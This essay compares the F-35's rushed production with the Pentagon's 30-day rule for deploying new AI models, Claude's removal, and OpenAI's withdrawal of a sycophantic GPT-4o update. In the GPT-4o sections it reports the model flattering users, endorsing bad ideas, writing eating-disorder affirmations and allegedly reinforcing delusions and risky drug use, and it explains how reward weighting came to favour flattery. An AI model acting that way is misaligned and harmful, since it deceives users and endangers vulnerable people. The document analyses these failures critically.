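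Lockheed delivered 110 aircraft in 2024, all of them late, by an average of 238 days, up from 61 days in 2023. In its 2025 report, GAO put TR-3 about three years behind schedule. TR-3's original price in 2018 was $712 million, and the Pentagon has since had to cover another $1.14 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. The cost estimate for Block 4 rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021, and the Pentagon hasn't published a newer one. The Pentagon originally promised 66 new Block 4 capabilities by 2026, but now plans to deliver a smaller set no earlier than 2031.

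Lockheed reportedly said in June 2025 that it had delivered the last software update TR-3 needed. But Pentagon contract managers found in January 2026 that TR-3 still didn't meet all its requirements, according to UNN's *Lockheed Martin reports record F-35 deliveries with two-year delay*. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *GAO Report* noted that the newer jets still couldn't fly in combat that June. The F-35s that the US used in its war with Iran ran on the previous system, TR-2, according to the Turkish site DonanımHaber's *F-35’lerin dev yazılım güncellemesi yapılamadı*, which cites Bloomberg.

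The US F-35 fleet has become less ready even as the US has bought more jets. In fiscal 2021, American F-35s could perform at least one of their missions 67% of the time and all of them 38%. By fiscal 2025 those figures had fallen to 44% and 25%, according to Marine Corps Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026). Air Force officials blamed part of the latest drop on new jets waiting for software, and the rest on corrosion and a lack of spare parts.

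*Pentagon, Lockheed agree to 10-year deal for 850 F-35 jets* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Pentagon and Lockheed agreed on a ten-year framework for at least 850 more F-35s for the US military, though the framework still needs approval and money from Congress. *Pentagon eyes biggest-ever F-35 deal* (The Straits Times, 2026) puts planned production at 156 a year. A long contract gives Lockheed and its suppliers the steady work that defenders of concurrency value, but it also makes production harder to slow if the next upgrade is late.

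GAO recommends that the programme use repeated cycles of design, testing and production, with more use of digital models, rather than go back to designing everything once and testing it at the end. It wants engineers to use the models to find faults sooner. The F-35's planners had instead treated models as a reason to expect few faults in testing, which was the faith in simulation that Kendall criticised.

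### Does concurrency usually cause overruns?

The F-35 is only one programme, and people remember it because it went badly. Glass compared 14 weapons that entered full-scale development in the 1970s and later reached the armed forces. He measured concurrency as the share of initial operational testing that was due to take place after the Pentagon approved production:

C = (t₂ − p) / (t₂ − t₁) × 100

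Here t₁ and t₂ are the start and end of testing, and p is the date of production approval. If testing takes twelve months and the Pentagon approves production after three, concurrency is 75%. Glass compared concurrency with the growth in each weapon's unit cost, adjusted for changes in quantity and economic assumptions, and with the delay before the first military unit was ready to use the weapon.

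| Programmes | Average concurrency | Average unit cost, as a share of the original estimate | Average delay, as a share of the planned schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four with high concurrency | 79% | 288% | 49% |
| Five with medium concurrency | 45% | 233% | 71% |
| Five with low concurrency | 15% | 193% | 59% |

Costs rose most in the most concurrent group, but the relationship was weak. The correlation between concurrency and cost growth was 0.38, so concurrency accounted for about 14% of the variation. With only 14 programmes, a correlation of that size could easily be chance. The correlation with delays was 0.12, so concurrency accounted for almost none of the variation in them. The averages also depend heavily on one weapon, the Copperhead artillery shell, which ended up costing more than five times its original estimate. Without it, the most concurrent group would average about 208%,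 less than the middle group. Programmes that waited for tests could also run late. The CH-53 helicopter had no concurrency, and its delay was longer than its entire planned schedule.

Birchler and colleagues studied 28 programmes and measured concurrency by funding instead of testing, as the share of a programme's research and development funding that fell in the same years as its production funding. They left out the last 5% because small upgrades often continue for years, and adjusted costs for inflation and the number of weapons bought. They expected programmes with a moderate overlap to do best, but found no consistent pattern. After they excluded one extreme case, their model of planned concurrency explained only about 2% of the variation in production cost growth.

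The one clear difference was in production cost growth, which averaged about 110% for programmes that planned less than 30% concurrency and about 50% for those that planned more. This contradicts the common view, but it doesn't show that overlap saves money. Managers may plan more overlap when they already trust the design, in which case the better design would explain the lower cost growth.

Birchler and colleagues conclude that there is no valid reason to avoid funding development and production in the same year. That goes too far, because both studies left out cancelled programmes. DIVAD, which Glass discusses as a failure of concurrency, is not among his 14 weapons. If concurrency sometimes makes a programme so expensive that the government cancels it, that damage would not appear in either study. The funding measure is also crude, because development money spent this year may be for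 a version the factory won't build for another decade.

Neither study supports the claim that concurrency generally causes overruns, though both are too small and too selective to rule it out. They also don't measure how many weapons had been built by the time a fault was found. The F-35 would score 100% on Glass's scale because its formal operational testing began long after production did. The Harpoon missile also scored 100%, but the scale doesn't distinguish a programme that starts production a month before its operational tests from one that starts a decade before. These results are compatible with Ramthun's view that concurrency may suit proven technology but not immature technology. Building a design early does little harm if it has few faults left.

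### The same fault in every aircraft

Concurrency increased the number of F-35s with design faults, though it didn't create most of those faults. At 125 aircraft a year, finding a fault one year later means up to 125 more aircraft to repair. The repairs are also slow. *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades* (Satam, 2026) reports that a Navy depot finished converting its first F-35Bs from TR-2 to TR-3 in June 2026. At that time only 13 of Britain's 47 F-35Bs had TR-3, Airforce Technology's *Snapshot* (2026) reported, and the programme has no plan to give future Block 4 capabilities to jets that still have the older TR-2 computer.

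An AI company can replace a model on its own servers for every customer at once, but TR-3's software needs a new processor in each jet. Lockheed could correct a fault on the production line once it had a new design, but mechanics had to fix the already delivered aircraft one at a time.

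## The Pentagon's rule that new models be in use within 30 days

On 9 January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's AI office to arrange with suppliers for "the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release". He called this "a primary procurement criterion" for future models. The order is part of a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the administration's new name for the Department of Defense.

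The rule only requires the AI office to make deployment within 30 days possible, so the department could still hold back a particular model. The rule may have more effect on which companies win contracts. In *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*, the law firm Holland & Knight told contractors that the Pentagon may now choose suppliers partly by how often they update their models.

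Hegseth also ordered a Barrier Removal Board to meet monthly, with the power to waive any requirement that isn't in a statute. He wants to eliminate "blockers" in testing, certification, security approval, contracting and hiring. He wrote that the department should treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment". He didn't say whether he meant the alignment of AI models or agreement among the department's own offices, which is a possible reading because the passage is about how fast the department learns.

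### Why the department wants the newest models

Hegseth's main argument is that military AI is a race that the faster learner will win. He says American companies improve their models so quickly that a force using models "months or years old" gives up much of its country's lead. He wants troops to try new tools in the field, report back within days and get a better version soon after, which is close to OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, also thinks the department has used too little AI in the past.

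Keeping an old model can also be unsafe, even though new models bring new faults. Hegseth wrote that models are becoming more robust as well as smarter. If a developer fixes a weakness that lets attackers manipulate its model, a six-month approval process leaves the military using the vulnerable version in the meantime.

The memorandum offers no evidence that delay is the greater risk. It probably is for a tool that summarises documents, where most mistakes do little harm and the time saved adds up, but it may well not be for a model that helps to choose targets, where an error that nobody looked for could kill people. Hegseth set the same 30-day deadline for all his priority projects, which include both kinds of use. Annett and Giordano accept that competition puts pressure on American forces to adopt AI quickly, but warn that the same pressure can make institutions less tolerant of thorough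 evaluation.

### Approvals that take three to six months

Before software can run on a military network, it needs an authorisation to operate, in which an official formally accepts the security risk. Courtney (2026), a Navy engineering officer, found in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* that getting one routinely takes three to six months or longer in the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Army's process is especially slow because approval for an office network doesn't cover equipment in the field, which needs a separate assessment. Courtney concluded that the existing processes cannot meet the 30-day rule. The Barrier Removal Board handles obstacles one case at a time, and only after they have come up.

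Authorisation is mainly about security, while operational testers judge whether a system does its job. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires these testers to have an independent set of test data that shares no examples with the developer's data and that the developer never sees. It must resemble real operations and include situations unlike those in training. Without such a set, a developer could train a system to pass the test, even by accident, and nobody would know how it would perform on anything else.

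But the manual doesn't apply to generative AI. The department said it would extend the manual once it had mature ways of testing such systems. The Pentagon's requirement for independent test data therefore doesn't cover the chatbots and agents that the 30-day rule is mostly about. That requirement would also be hard to apply as written, because a buyer who hasn't seen a model's training data can't check whether the test data overlaps with it. Testers could get most of the benefit by writing new questions and keeping them secret.

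Congress has started to fill this gap, but slowly. The 2026 defence authorisation act became law three weeks before Hegseth signed his memorandum. Its section on assessing AI models, which an online archive of AI laws reproduces as AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), sets three main deadlines:

- by 1 June 2026, the department must set up a team to oversee the assessment of AI models
- by 1 June 2027, the team must finish a standard framework, including test procedures
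- by 1 January 2028, the department must have assessed all its major AI systems

A major system must have at least 500 users a year and meet other conditions. The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive these duties, because they are set by statute. But the section doesn't forbid the department from using a model before assessing it, so a model could enter service under the 30-day rule and become obsolete before the framework exists.

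According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), the department had a separate deadline of 180 days from the act's passage to write a security policy for AI. Courtney worries that neither the act nor the memorandum makes deliberate attacks on a model part of operational testing. A model could perform well in its tests and still be easy for an enemy to manipulate.

The House Armed Services Committee has since published draft text for the 2027 act that has not become law. It includes one section on a framework for deploying AI models rapidly and another on reporting AI incidents.

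### Out of date on the first day

Suppose a developer releases a new model every six weeks and the Pentagon submits each one for authorisation on the day it comes out. If authorisation takes T weeks and releases are r weeks apart, the number of newer models on the approved model's first day is

n = T / r, rounded down

If review takes 13 weeks (T = 13), the approved model is already two releases behind (n = 2) when the department first uses it, and four behind if review takes 26 weeks. The department then uses it for six weeks until the next approval, when it is 19 to 32 weeks old. With a 26-week review, officials would also have four or five models under review at once.

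With a 30-day limit, n is 0. The model would be the newest available for its first 12 days in use, and 72 days old when its successor replaced it. This large improvement explains why Hegseth wanted a deadline. Some developers release models faster than this, as Google did in autumn 2026, so even a 30-day process could deliver an outdated model.

Going from 13 or 26 weeks to 30 days cuts the time by 67% or 84%. Part of that time is paperwork and waiting, which can be cut without harm. The department is piloting AI agents that draft some of the paperwork for authorisations, according to *Cameron Stanley*, an article on the department's AI chief (Edwards, 2026). If the drafts are accurate, they save time without removing a test.

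Other work is harder to shorten. Testers need time to collect realistic data, try the model inside each system that will use it, watch how operators work with it and let specialists attack it. If the security review took three weeks of the 30 days, nine days would be left for everything else, and the next model would arrive 12 days after the deadline. Automated security scans and standard benchmarks would fit easily, but most field trials wouldn't, so the department would have to rely more on the developer's own system card.

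Courtney proposes matching the length of the review to the risk. Chatbots and other office tools would get an automated check within 72 hours. Tools for intelligence analysis or logistics would get a 15-day review if another service had already certified them. Weapons, targeting and other safety-critical systems would go through the full test process. Most everyday uses would be approved before Hegseth's deadline, which would no longer apply to the few uses where a mistake could kill people. But one general-purpose model can do all three kinds of work, so the department would have to approve uses as well as models and make sure that staff kept to the approved uses.

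The department could also start testing earlier. Hegseth's 30 days run from public release, and developers often have a model working internally well before then. If a supplier gave military testers access eight weeks before release, they would have about 12 weeks and could still meet the deadline. The 2026 act helps too, since the new framework must let the department use assessments by other government agencies, some of which may see models before release. But early testers would be examining an unfinished model and would have to repeat some tests on the final version.

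### What happened after January

Three days after signing the memorandum, Hegseth announced that Pentagon networks, including classified ones, would offer Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI (Defense One, *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy*, 2026). The natural place for unclassified work was GenAI.mil, which the department had opened to its three million staff and contractors in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. In June, OpenAI said it expected ChatGPT to join the platform in early July (Konkel and Kelley, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*, 2026).

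*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that both models arrived on 31 August. Grok arrived 33 weeks after Hegseth's announcement. Both are approved for sensitive unclassified information, and MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* lists market research and supply chains among the intended uses of Grok.

Adding a new supplier is harder than updating a model from one already on the platform, so these delays don't show that the 30-day rule has failed. Courtney suggests that GenAI.mil could speed up later models if the department authorises the platform as a whole, but the first models took about as long to add as they would have under the old process.

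Staff may also gain less from a newer model than from better access to the one they have. At a conference in September, a US official told Vincent (2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*) that 20 minutes with a paid Claude subscription at home could replace four hours on government systems. The 30-day rule would not address the official's complaints that GenAI.mil had no API and couldn't work inside an email inbox.

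### How buying a model differs from buying an aircraft

The F-35 programme departed from "fly before you buy", but the rule remains a useful standard for seeing what is different about AI.

| | Military hardware | A frontier AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the buyer orders | A weapon with a fixed specification | A general tool whose uses staff keep discovering |
| How the design changes | Slowly, with each change open to inspection | Every few weeks or months, when the supplier trains a new version |
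| Who tests it | The buyer's own testers, as well as the contractor | Mostly the developer, who also writes the report |
| How the buyer corrects a fault | Mechanics rebuild each vehicle or aircraft | An administrator switches the server to another approved model |
| What correction leaves behind | Lost time and money, and any harm from earlier use | Work, habits and decisions that came from the faulty model |

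Testers can work from a list of checks when a system has a fixed specification, but no such list can be complete for a general-purpose model. Pentagon staff have used GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress (Hale, 2026, *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*), and a model that writes clear reports may still be bad at judging intelligence. A model can also give different answers to the same question. Lugo and Davis (2026), in *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, conclude that exhaustive testing of such systems isn't feasible.

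Frequent changes by the supplier also make old tests less useful. Lugo and Davis took an imaginary AI programme and an ordinary software programme through the planning stage of the Pentagon's software-buying process to see whether official guidance helped staff at each decision. The guidance was solid on cybersecurity and on building systems from separate parts, but weak or missing on tracing a model's origins, deciding when to retrain it and noticing when its performance had slipped. Hegseth's rule makes noticing these declines more urgent. Courtney points out that Hegseth's monthly progress reports concentrate on new systems instead of older ones that may be getting worse.

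The Pentagon's dependence on the developer's tests is easier to fix. Flying an F-35 is expensive, while testers can ask a model thousands of questions in an afternoon. If the Pentagon built its own secret test sets for its most common and most dangerous uses, it could rerun them on each new release. It would mainly need people who know the work well enough to write the questions and judge the answers.

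The best reason to accept less testing of AI than of aircraft is that a faulty model on a server can be switched for another, but this helps only if a replacement is ready. If a department needs six months to authorise another model, it can turn off a faulty one immediately, but its staff will have nothing to use in the meantime. Hegseth's memorandum orders modular systems with parts that other suppliers can replace quickly, and the Pentagon soon had to find out how easily it could replace its most important model.

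### Removing Claude took seven months

Anthropic's Claude was the only AI model on the Pentagon's classified networks in February 2026, where it ran through the data company Palantir. Hegseth's memorandum required contracts to allow "any lawful use" of a model. Anthropic wanted to keep prohibiting Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the company's technology immediately but gave the Pentagon six months, as CBS News reported in *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's AI technology*. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk the same day.

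A memo of 6 March gave commanders and contractors 180 days, until 2 September, to remove Anthropic's products. The memo covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The department's chief information officer would consider exemptions only for critical work with no viable alternative.

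The department missed the deadline. On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved to other models. On 5 October, 220 days after Trump's order, the department told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products.

Accounts of the removal conflict. Michael said the department had moved all the work in Maven, Palantir's platform for organising intelligence, months earlier. But several people told the BBC that Claude had been part of Maven and that the military was still using Claude the week before the October statement, including in operations against Iran. MyJoyOnline's *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, a reprint of the BBC's report, quotes Lauren Kahn, a former US defence official, saying the delay showed that such tools are "not just plug and play".

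The new models may be good replacements. Michael said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found Grok faster than both. Palantir's technology chief said the change had not disrupted operations (Belfiore, 2026, *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic*), but both he and Michael had an interest in the switch looking easy.

Seven months is a poor estimate of how long an emergency replacement would take. The department had a six-month deadline, the war with Iran began the day after Trump's order, and the department had to bring in new suppliers instead of updating a model. If it had found a dangerous fault in Claude, it could have cut it off much sooner, but analysts would have lost their main AI tool during a war.

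Michael has called the Pentagon's reliance on a single model a mistake. He wants it to have several, because the leading company can change from month to month. This is a good argument for having several approved models ready, but a weaker one for approving each within 30 days, since an older model can still serve as a fallback.

Litigation over the removal continues. In August a federal district judge ruled against the Pentagon under one law. On 25 September an appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion under another, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). In November the government opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026).

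Part of the appeals ruling fits badly with the 30-day rule. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after deployment. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the court still counted it against Anthropic that it had trained the model and could in theory send updates. Any supplier that meets Hegseth's deadline also trains its models and sends updates. The department is therefore asking all its suppliers for an ability that helped to justify excluding Anthropic, although the court also had other evidence, including cases in which Claude had refused government requests.

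Excluding a company also means losing its models' capabilities. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a court filing in which 17 former officials pointed to the Pentagon's continued interest in Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model with advanced cyber abilities. They also feared that developers would offer fewer safeguards if a company could be excluded for any safeguard the Pentagon disliked.

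Switching models leaves in place the tools that staff built around the old one. By July, GenAI.mil had 1.7 million users and more than 100,000 custom agents, small assistants that staff had set up for particular tasks. Instructions that work well with one model may work badly with another, so someone has to check the important ones after each switch. With a new release every six weeks, that would mean almost nine rounds of checking a year.

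The habits people form when using AI can last longer than any model. One official told Vincent that staff must run their work through AI at least once before bringing it to the official's office. The rule is meant to make people learn a new skill, and it probably does. But people who stop doing a task themselves may get worse at it, and then they are less able to notice a model's mistakes or to manage without one.

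The decisions a model has influenced are the hardest to undo. Claude helped the military sort intelligence during a war, and replacing it in October did nothing to correct any errors in what it had produced since February. If a serious fault were found in such a model, the department would need records of which analyses it had influenced and who had acted on them. Lockheed can find every F-35 with a faulty part, but a model's summary may have passed through several briefings into an order with no record of which model wrote it.

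## The GPT-4o update that was withdrawn within days

The Pentagon took seven months to replace Claude. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and completely withdrew it within five days. The update had made the model sycophantic, meaning that it told people what they wanted to hear. ChatGPT flattered its users and endorsed bad ideas, some of them dangerous. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness. ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*

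### Five days in April

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* said GPT-4o would now save memories at better moments and solve more science and maths problems. They also mentioned "subtle changes" that would make it more proactive in conversation.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, staff could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions ChatGPT receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. Free users got the old version back first, and paying users followed on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

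Changing the model's instructions would probably not have been enough. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited by The Decoder, said that once training has made a model sycophantic, the behaviour is in its weights and nobody can simply switch it off. OpenAI could replace the weights because it ran the model on its own servers and had kept the earlier version.

### How training came to reward flattery

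OpenAI published two explanations. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared within days and blamed the company's focus on short-term feedback from users. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary on the episode, called that explanation "paper thin". The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, followed on 2 May 2025 and was much more detailed.

OpenAI shapes a model's behavior partly through reinforcement learning, in which several reward signals score the model's answers. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

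An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that training compares an honest answer with a flattering one, and that each gets the score

S = w × P + (1 − w) × F

Here P is the score from the main signal, F is the score from users' feedback, and w is the weight of the main signal. If the honest answer gets 0.8 from the main signal and 0.5 from users, and the flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.8, the honest answer scores higher whenever w is above 0.5. If w starts at 0.6 and each of three changes lowers it by 0.04, any one of them alone leaves it at 0.56 and does no visible harm. All three together lower it to 0.48, and training starts to favour flattery.

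### The tests that GPT-4o passed

OpenAI also tested the combined update before releasing it. Automated tests covered skills such as maths and coding, as well as personality and general usefulness. Safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, though they also covered questions about suicide and health. In an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings and habits with those of other users.

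The automated tests generally looked good, and people in the A/B test seemed to like the update. But none of the tests used to decide on a launch measured sycophancy. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for a while, and OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, already discouraged it.

The A/B test was a poor check for flattery. OpenAI had trained the model partly on users' ratings and then used similar ratings to decide whether the training had worked. If people like flattery in the moment, a model that learned to flatter them will do well on such a test.

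OpenAI's expert testers came closest to catching the problem. Nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style, but several said the model felt slightly off. The company weighed these impressions against its favourable metrics and released the update because the users who tried it had liked it. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

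A vague impression from a few testers is weak evidence, so the decision is understandable. But waiting would have done little harm, because the update was a routine improvement to a model that hundreds of millions of people were already using, and they would have kept the existing version during another week of testing.

OpenAI also had warnings from outside the release process. In March 2025, researchers published work on heavy ChatGPT users, and executives were receiving emails from people who described strange, revelatory conversations with the chatbot. The people who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to MIT Media Lab's copy of the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*. ChatGPT may not have caused those outcomes, since lonely or distressed people may use it more. OpenAI's safety researchers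 suggested prompting people to take breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and poorly designed, and the company shelved the idea for months.

So real use had revealed part of the problem before the April update made it obvious. OpenAI acknowledged in May that its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of its release process. It also said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A test that was reasonable when written in 2024 could therefore have missed how people would use the model in 2025.

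### Did the new release process work?

OpenAI promised these changes in its second account:

- treat deception, hallucination, unreliability and bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the numbers look good
- add tests for sycophancy and measure more carefully whether models follow the Model Spec
- improve the automated and A/B tests, and give more weight to hands-on testing
- let volunteers try some updates before release
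- announce even subtle changes and explain their known limitations

The first account had also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several default personalities.

The evidence that these changes worked is mixed. OpenAI's release notes up to August 2026 record no other withdrawal for sycophancy, which is mildly encouraging. But outsiders can't count the updates that the new rules blocked, because those would normally leave no public trace.

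In June 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected an increase in content that might break the company's rules. The tests before release had again missed a fault. In January 2026, the company accidentally reduced GPT-5.2's thinking time in its "Extended" setting and took 25 days to restore it. This mistake was much less serious, but OpenAI had said after the sycophancy episode that there was no such thing as a small launch.

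OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about announcements. It now announces minor changes in tone, such as a March 2026 update that made GPT-5.3 Instant use fewer phrases like "You'll never believe…". But the notes for that update and for two others in February and March list no known limitations.

OpenAI was slower to address emotional reliance. In August 2025, it admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. That October, nearly six months after the rollback, it extended the Model Spec's guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging language that could isolate users or make them rely on ChatGPT emotionally. It also changed its safety testing for future models, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*.

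### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025, OpenAI faced the opposite difficulty. It had a newer model, and many people did not want it.

On 7 August OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o and several other models at the same time. Willison (2025) noted in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* that users got no transition period. Old GPT-4o conversations continued with GPT-5 when users opened them. Wu (2026) recounts in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI asked GPT-4o to write its own eulogy during the launch demonstration.

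Users protested immediately. One person wrote in a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes that GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression, according to Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash*. Others missed writing fiction and roleplaying with it. On 8 August, Altman promised to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August all paying users could select it again. He also promised "plenty of notice" if OpenAI ever removed it.

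OpenAI was therefore selling access to a model about a week after acknowledging the model's failures with vulnerable users. The decision is still defensible. Willison cites Casey Fiesler, a professor who comments on technology ethics, who argues that a chatbot should be much more careful with life advice, but that losing it without warning can hurt someone who already depends on it.

In September, OpenAI compromised by having ChatGPT pass some sensitive conversations to a different model, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. This probably protected some people, and it let OpenAI replace the model only where it was most worried. It also angered users who felt they were no longer talking to the model they had selected. OpenAI had described the switching in a blog post earlier that month, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained it publicly on 27 September after users noticed it.

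### What they were attached to

Two studies of posts on X under the hashtag #keep4o describe this attachment. In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) analysed 1,482 English posts from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% expressed a personal bond with GPT-4o, such as friendship or grief, and 13% described relying on it for work. Some people had named their companion and believed it could not exist on another model, including one who wrote that without GPT-4o, "he's not Rui".

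Lai also linked users' anger to the way OpenAI removed the model. Of the 31 posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed", 52% also demanded rights or a say in the decision, compared with 15% of posts that said little or nothing about losing a choice. Lai treats this as suggestive, because there were only 31 such posts and the study can't show cause. If the link is causal, longer notice and an optional transition would have prevented some of the anger, though perhaps not much of the grief.

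Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages between August 2025 and March 2026 and classified them with GPT-4o mini, a small model related to the retired GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37% mentioned trust or a continuing relationship, and 31% mentioned its style or the quality of its answers. Another 28% said that no other model was an adequate substitute. Of the posts clear enough to classify, only 2.3% were mainly about switching to something else.

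Neither study shows how common such attachment was. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, while ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users in August 2025. People who join a campaign also probably feel more strongly than those who don't. But Axios' *The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality* (2025) reports that studies by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab found the heaviest users were likely to consider ChatGPT a friend.

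*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, argues that research on companion chatbots supports reading the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgment about lost abilities. That seems too narrow, since many people also complained about the effect on their work or about having no choice. The paper also relays a more useful warning from another researcher, that a model tuned for emotional closeness can lead its users to fight its removal. A developer may then find it hardest to withdraw the models that people depend on most. The protest kept GPT-4o in ChatGPT for another six months.

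### A retirement in stages

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that GPT-4o would leave ChatGPT in 15 days. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, and that newer models now had more warmth and more ways to adjust their personality. Removal from ChatGPT did not end all access:

| Date | Where GPT-4o stopped being available |
|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT, except for some assistants that organisations had built |
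| 17 February 2026 | The API version based on the latest ChatGPT model |
| 3 April 2026 | Those organisations' assistants |
| 23 October 2026 (scheduled) | The original version from May 2024, in the API |
| 14 January 2027 (scheduled) | The remaining text versions in the API |

The 0.1% figure is less decisive than it looks, since it would represent about 700,000 people if OpenAI meant a share of its 700 million weekly users. ITHome's *下架 8 个月，GPT-4o 的拯救行动居然还在继续*, a Chinese report on the campaign, describes a petition that also objected that ChatGPT kept moving users to GPT-5, so they had to switch back by hand, and that free users couldn't choose GPT-4o at all. The figure counts only the people who still used GPT-4o under those conditions, and more may have wanted it.

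Fifteen days was also too short to count as "plenty of notice". OpenAI later gave ChatGPT users 30 days' notice for GPT-4.5 and 90 for o3. It gave developers three months for the final API versions of GPT-4o, although it promises at least six for generally available models unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster shutdown.

Some users were building their own replacements for GPT-4o before the deadline, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. On 28 February, more than 30 people held a vigil with hundreds of paper cranes outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. By October, a petition to keep the model had 23,930 signatures, and campaigners were asking OpenAI to publish the weights or at least promise not to delete them.

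Keeping the weights in storage would cost OpenAI little and leave it free to change its mind. Publishing them would permanently give users what they want, but OpenAI could no longer withdraw a faulty version for everyone, as it did in April 2025.

### What the lawsuits allege

Several people have sued OpenAI over conversations with GPT-4o. Their complaints give one side's account, and none of the reports on the lawsuits mentions a court finding that the model caused a death or an injury.

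- **Sam Nelson**, a 19-year-old student, died of an accidental overdose. His family alleges that on 31 May 2025 ChatGPT encouraged him to combine two drugs without telling him the mixture could kill him, according to Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*. OpenAI replied that he had used a version that is no longer available and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.
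- **Alice Carrier**, a web developer in Montreal, died by suicide in July 2025. Her mother alleges that the chatbot's design led to her death, as CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* reported. The complaint states that Carrier expressed suicidal thoughts about 41 times from January 2024 onwards and that OpenAI never alerted anyone. Some of that period was before GPT-4o existed.
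- **Michael Lines**, who has bipolar disorder, survived a suicide attempt. He alleges that in 2025 ChatGPT turned a manic episode into a delusion lasting weeks by affirming his belief that he was Jesus Christ, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026).

By June 2026, OpenAI faced at least 18 related lawsuits in a coordinated California proceeding, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*. Complaints from November 2025 also concern GPT-4o's original launch in May 2024. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into one week to release the model a day before an expected announcement from Google.

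OpenAI has acknowledged that the April update could validate users' doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive actions, and that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion. These admissions make the allegations more plausible, but they don't establish what happened in any of these conversations or whether a different answer would have changed the outcome.

### What the rollback left in place

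OpenAI withdrew the April update before the alleged drug advice of 31 May 2025 in the Nelson case and the last of the conversations in the Carrier case. If those allegations are true, the restored version was dangerous too. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* noted at the time that ChatGPT had been reinforcing some people's delusions for a while and that the update had made this much worse. A rollback removes what the latest update added, but not faults that the earlier version already had.

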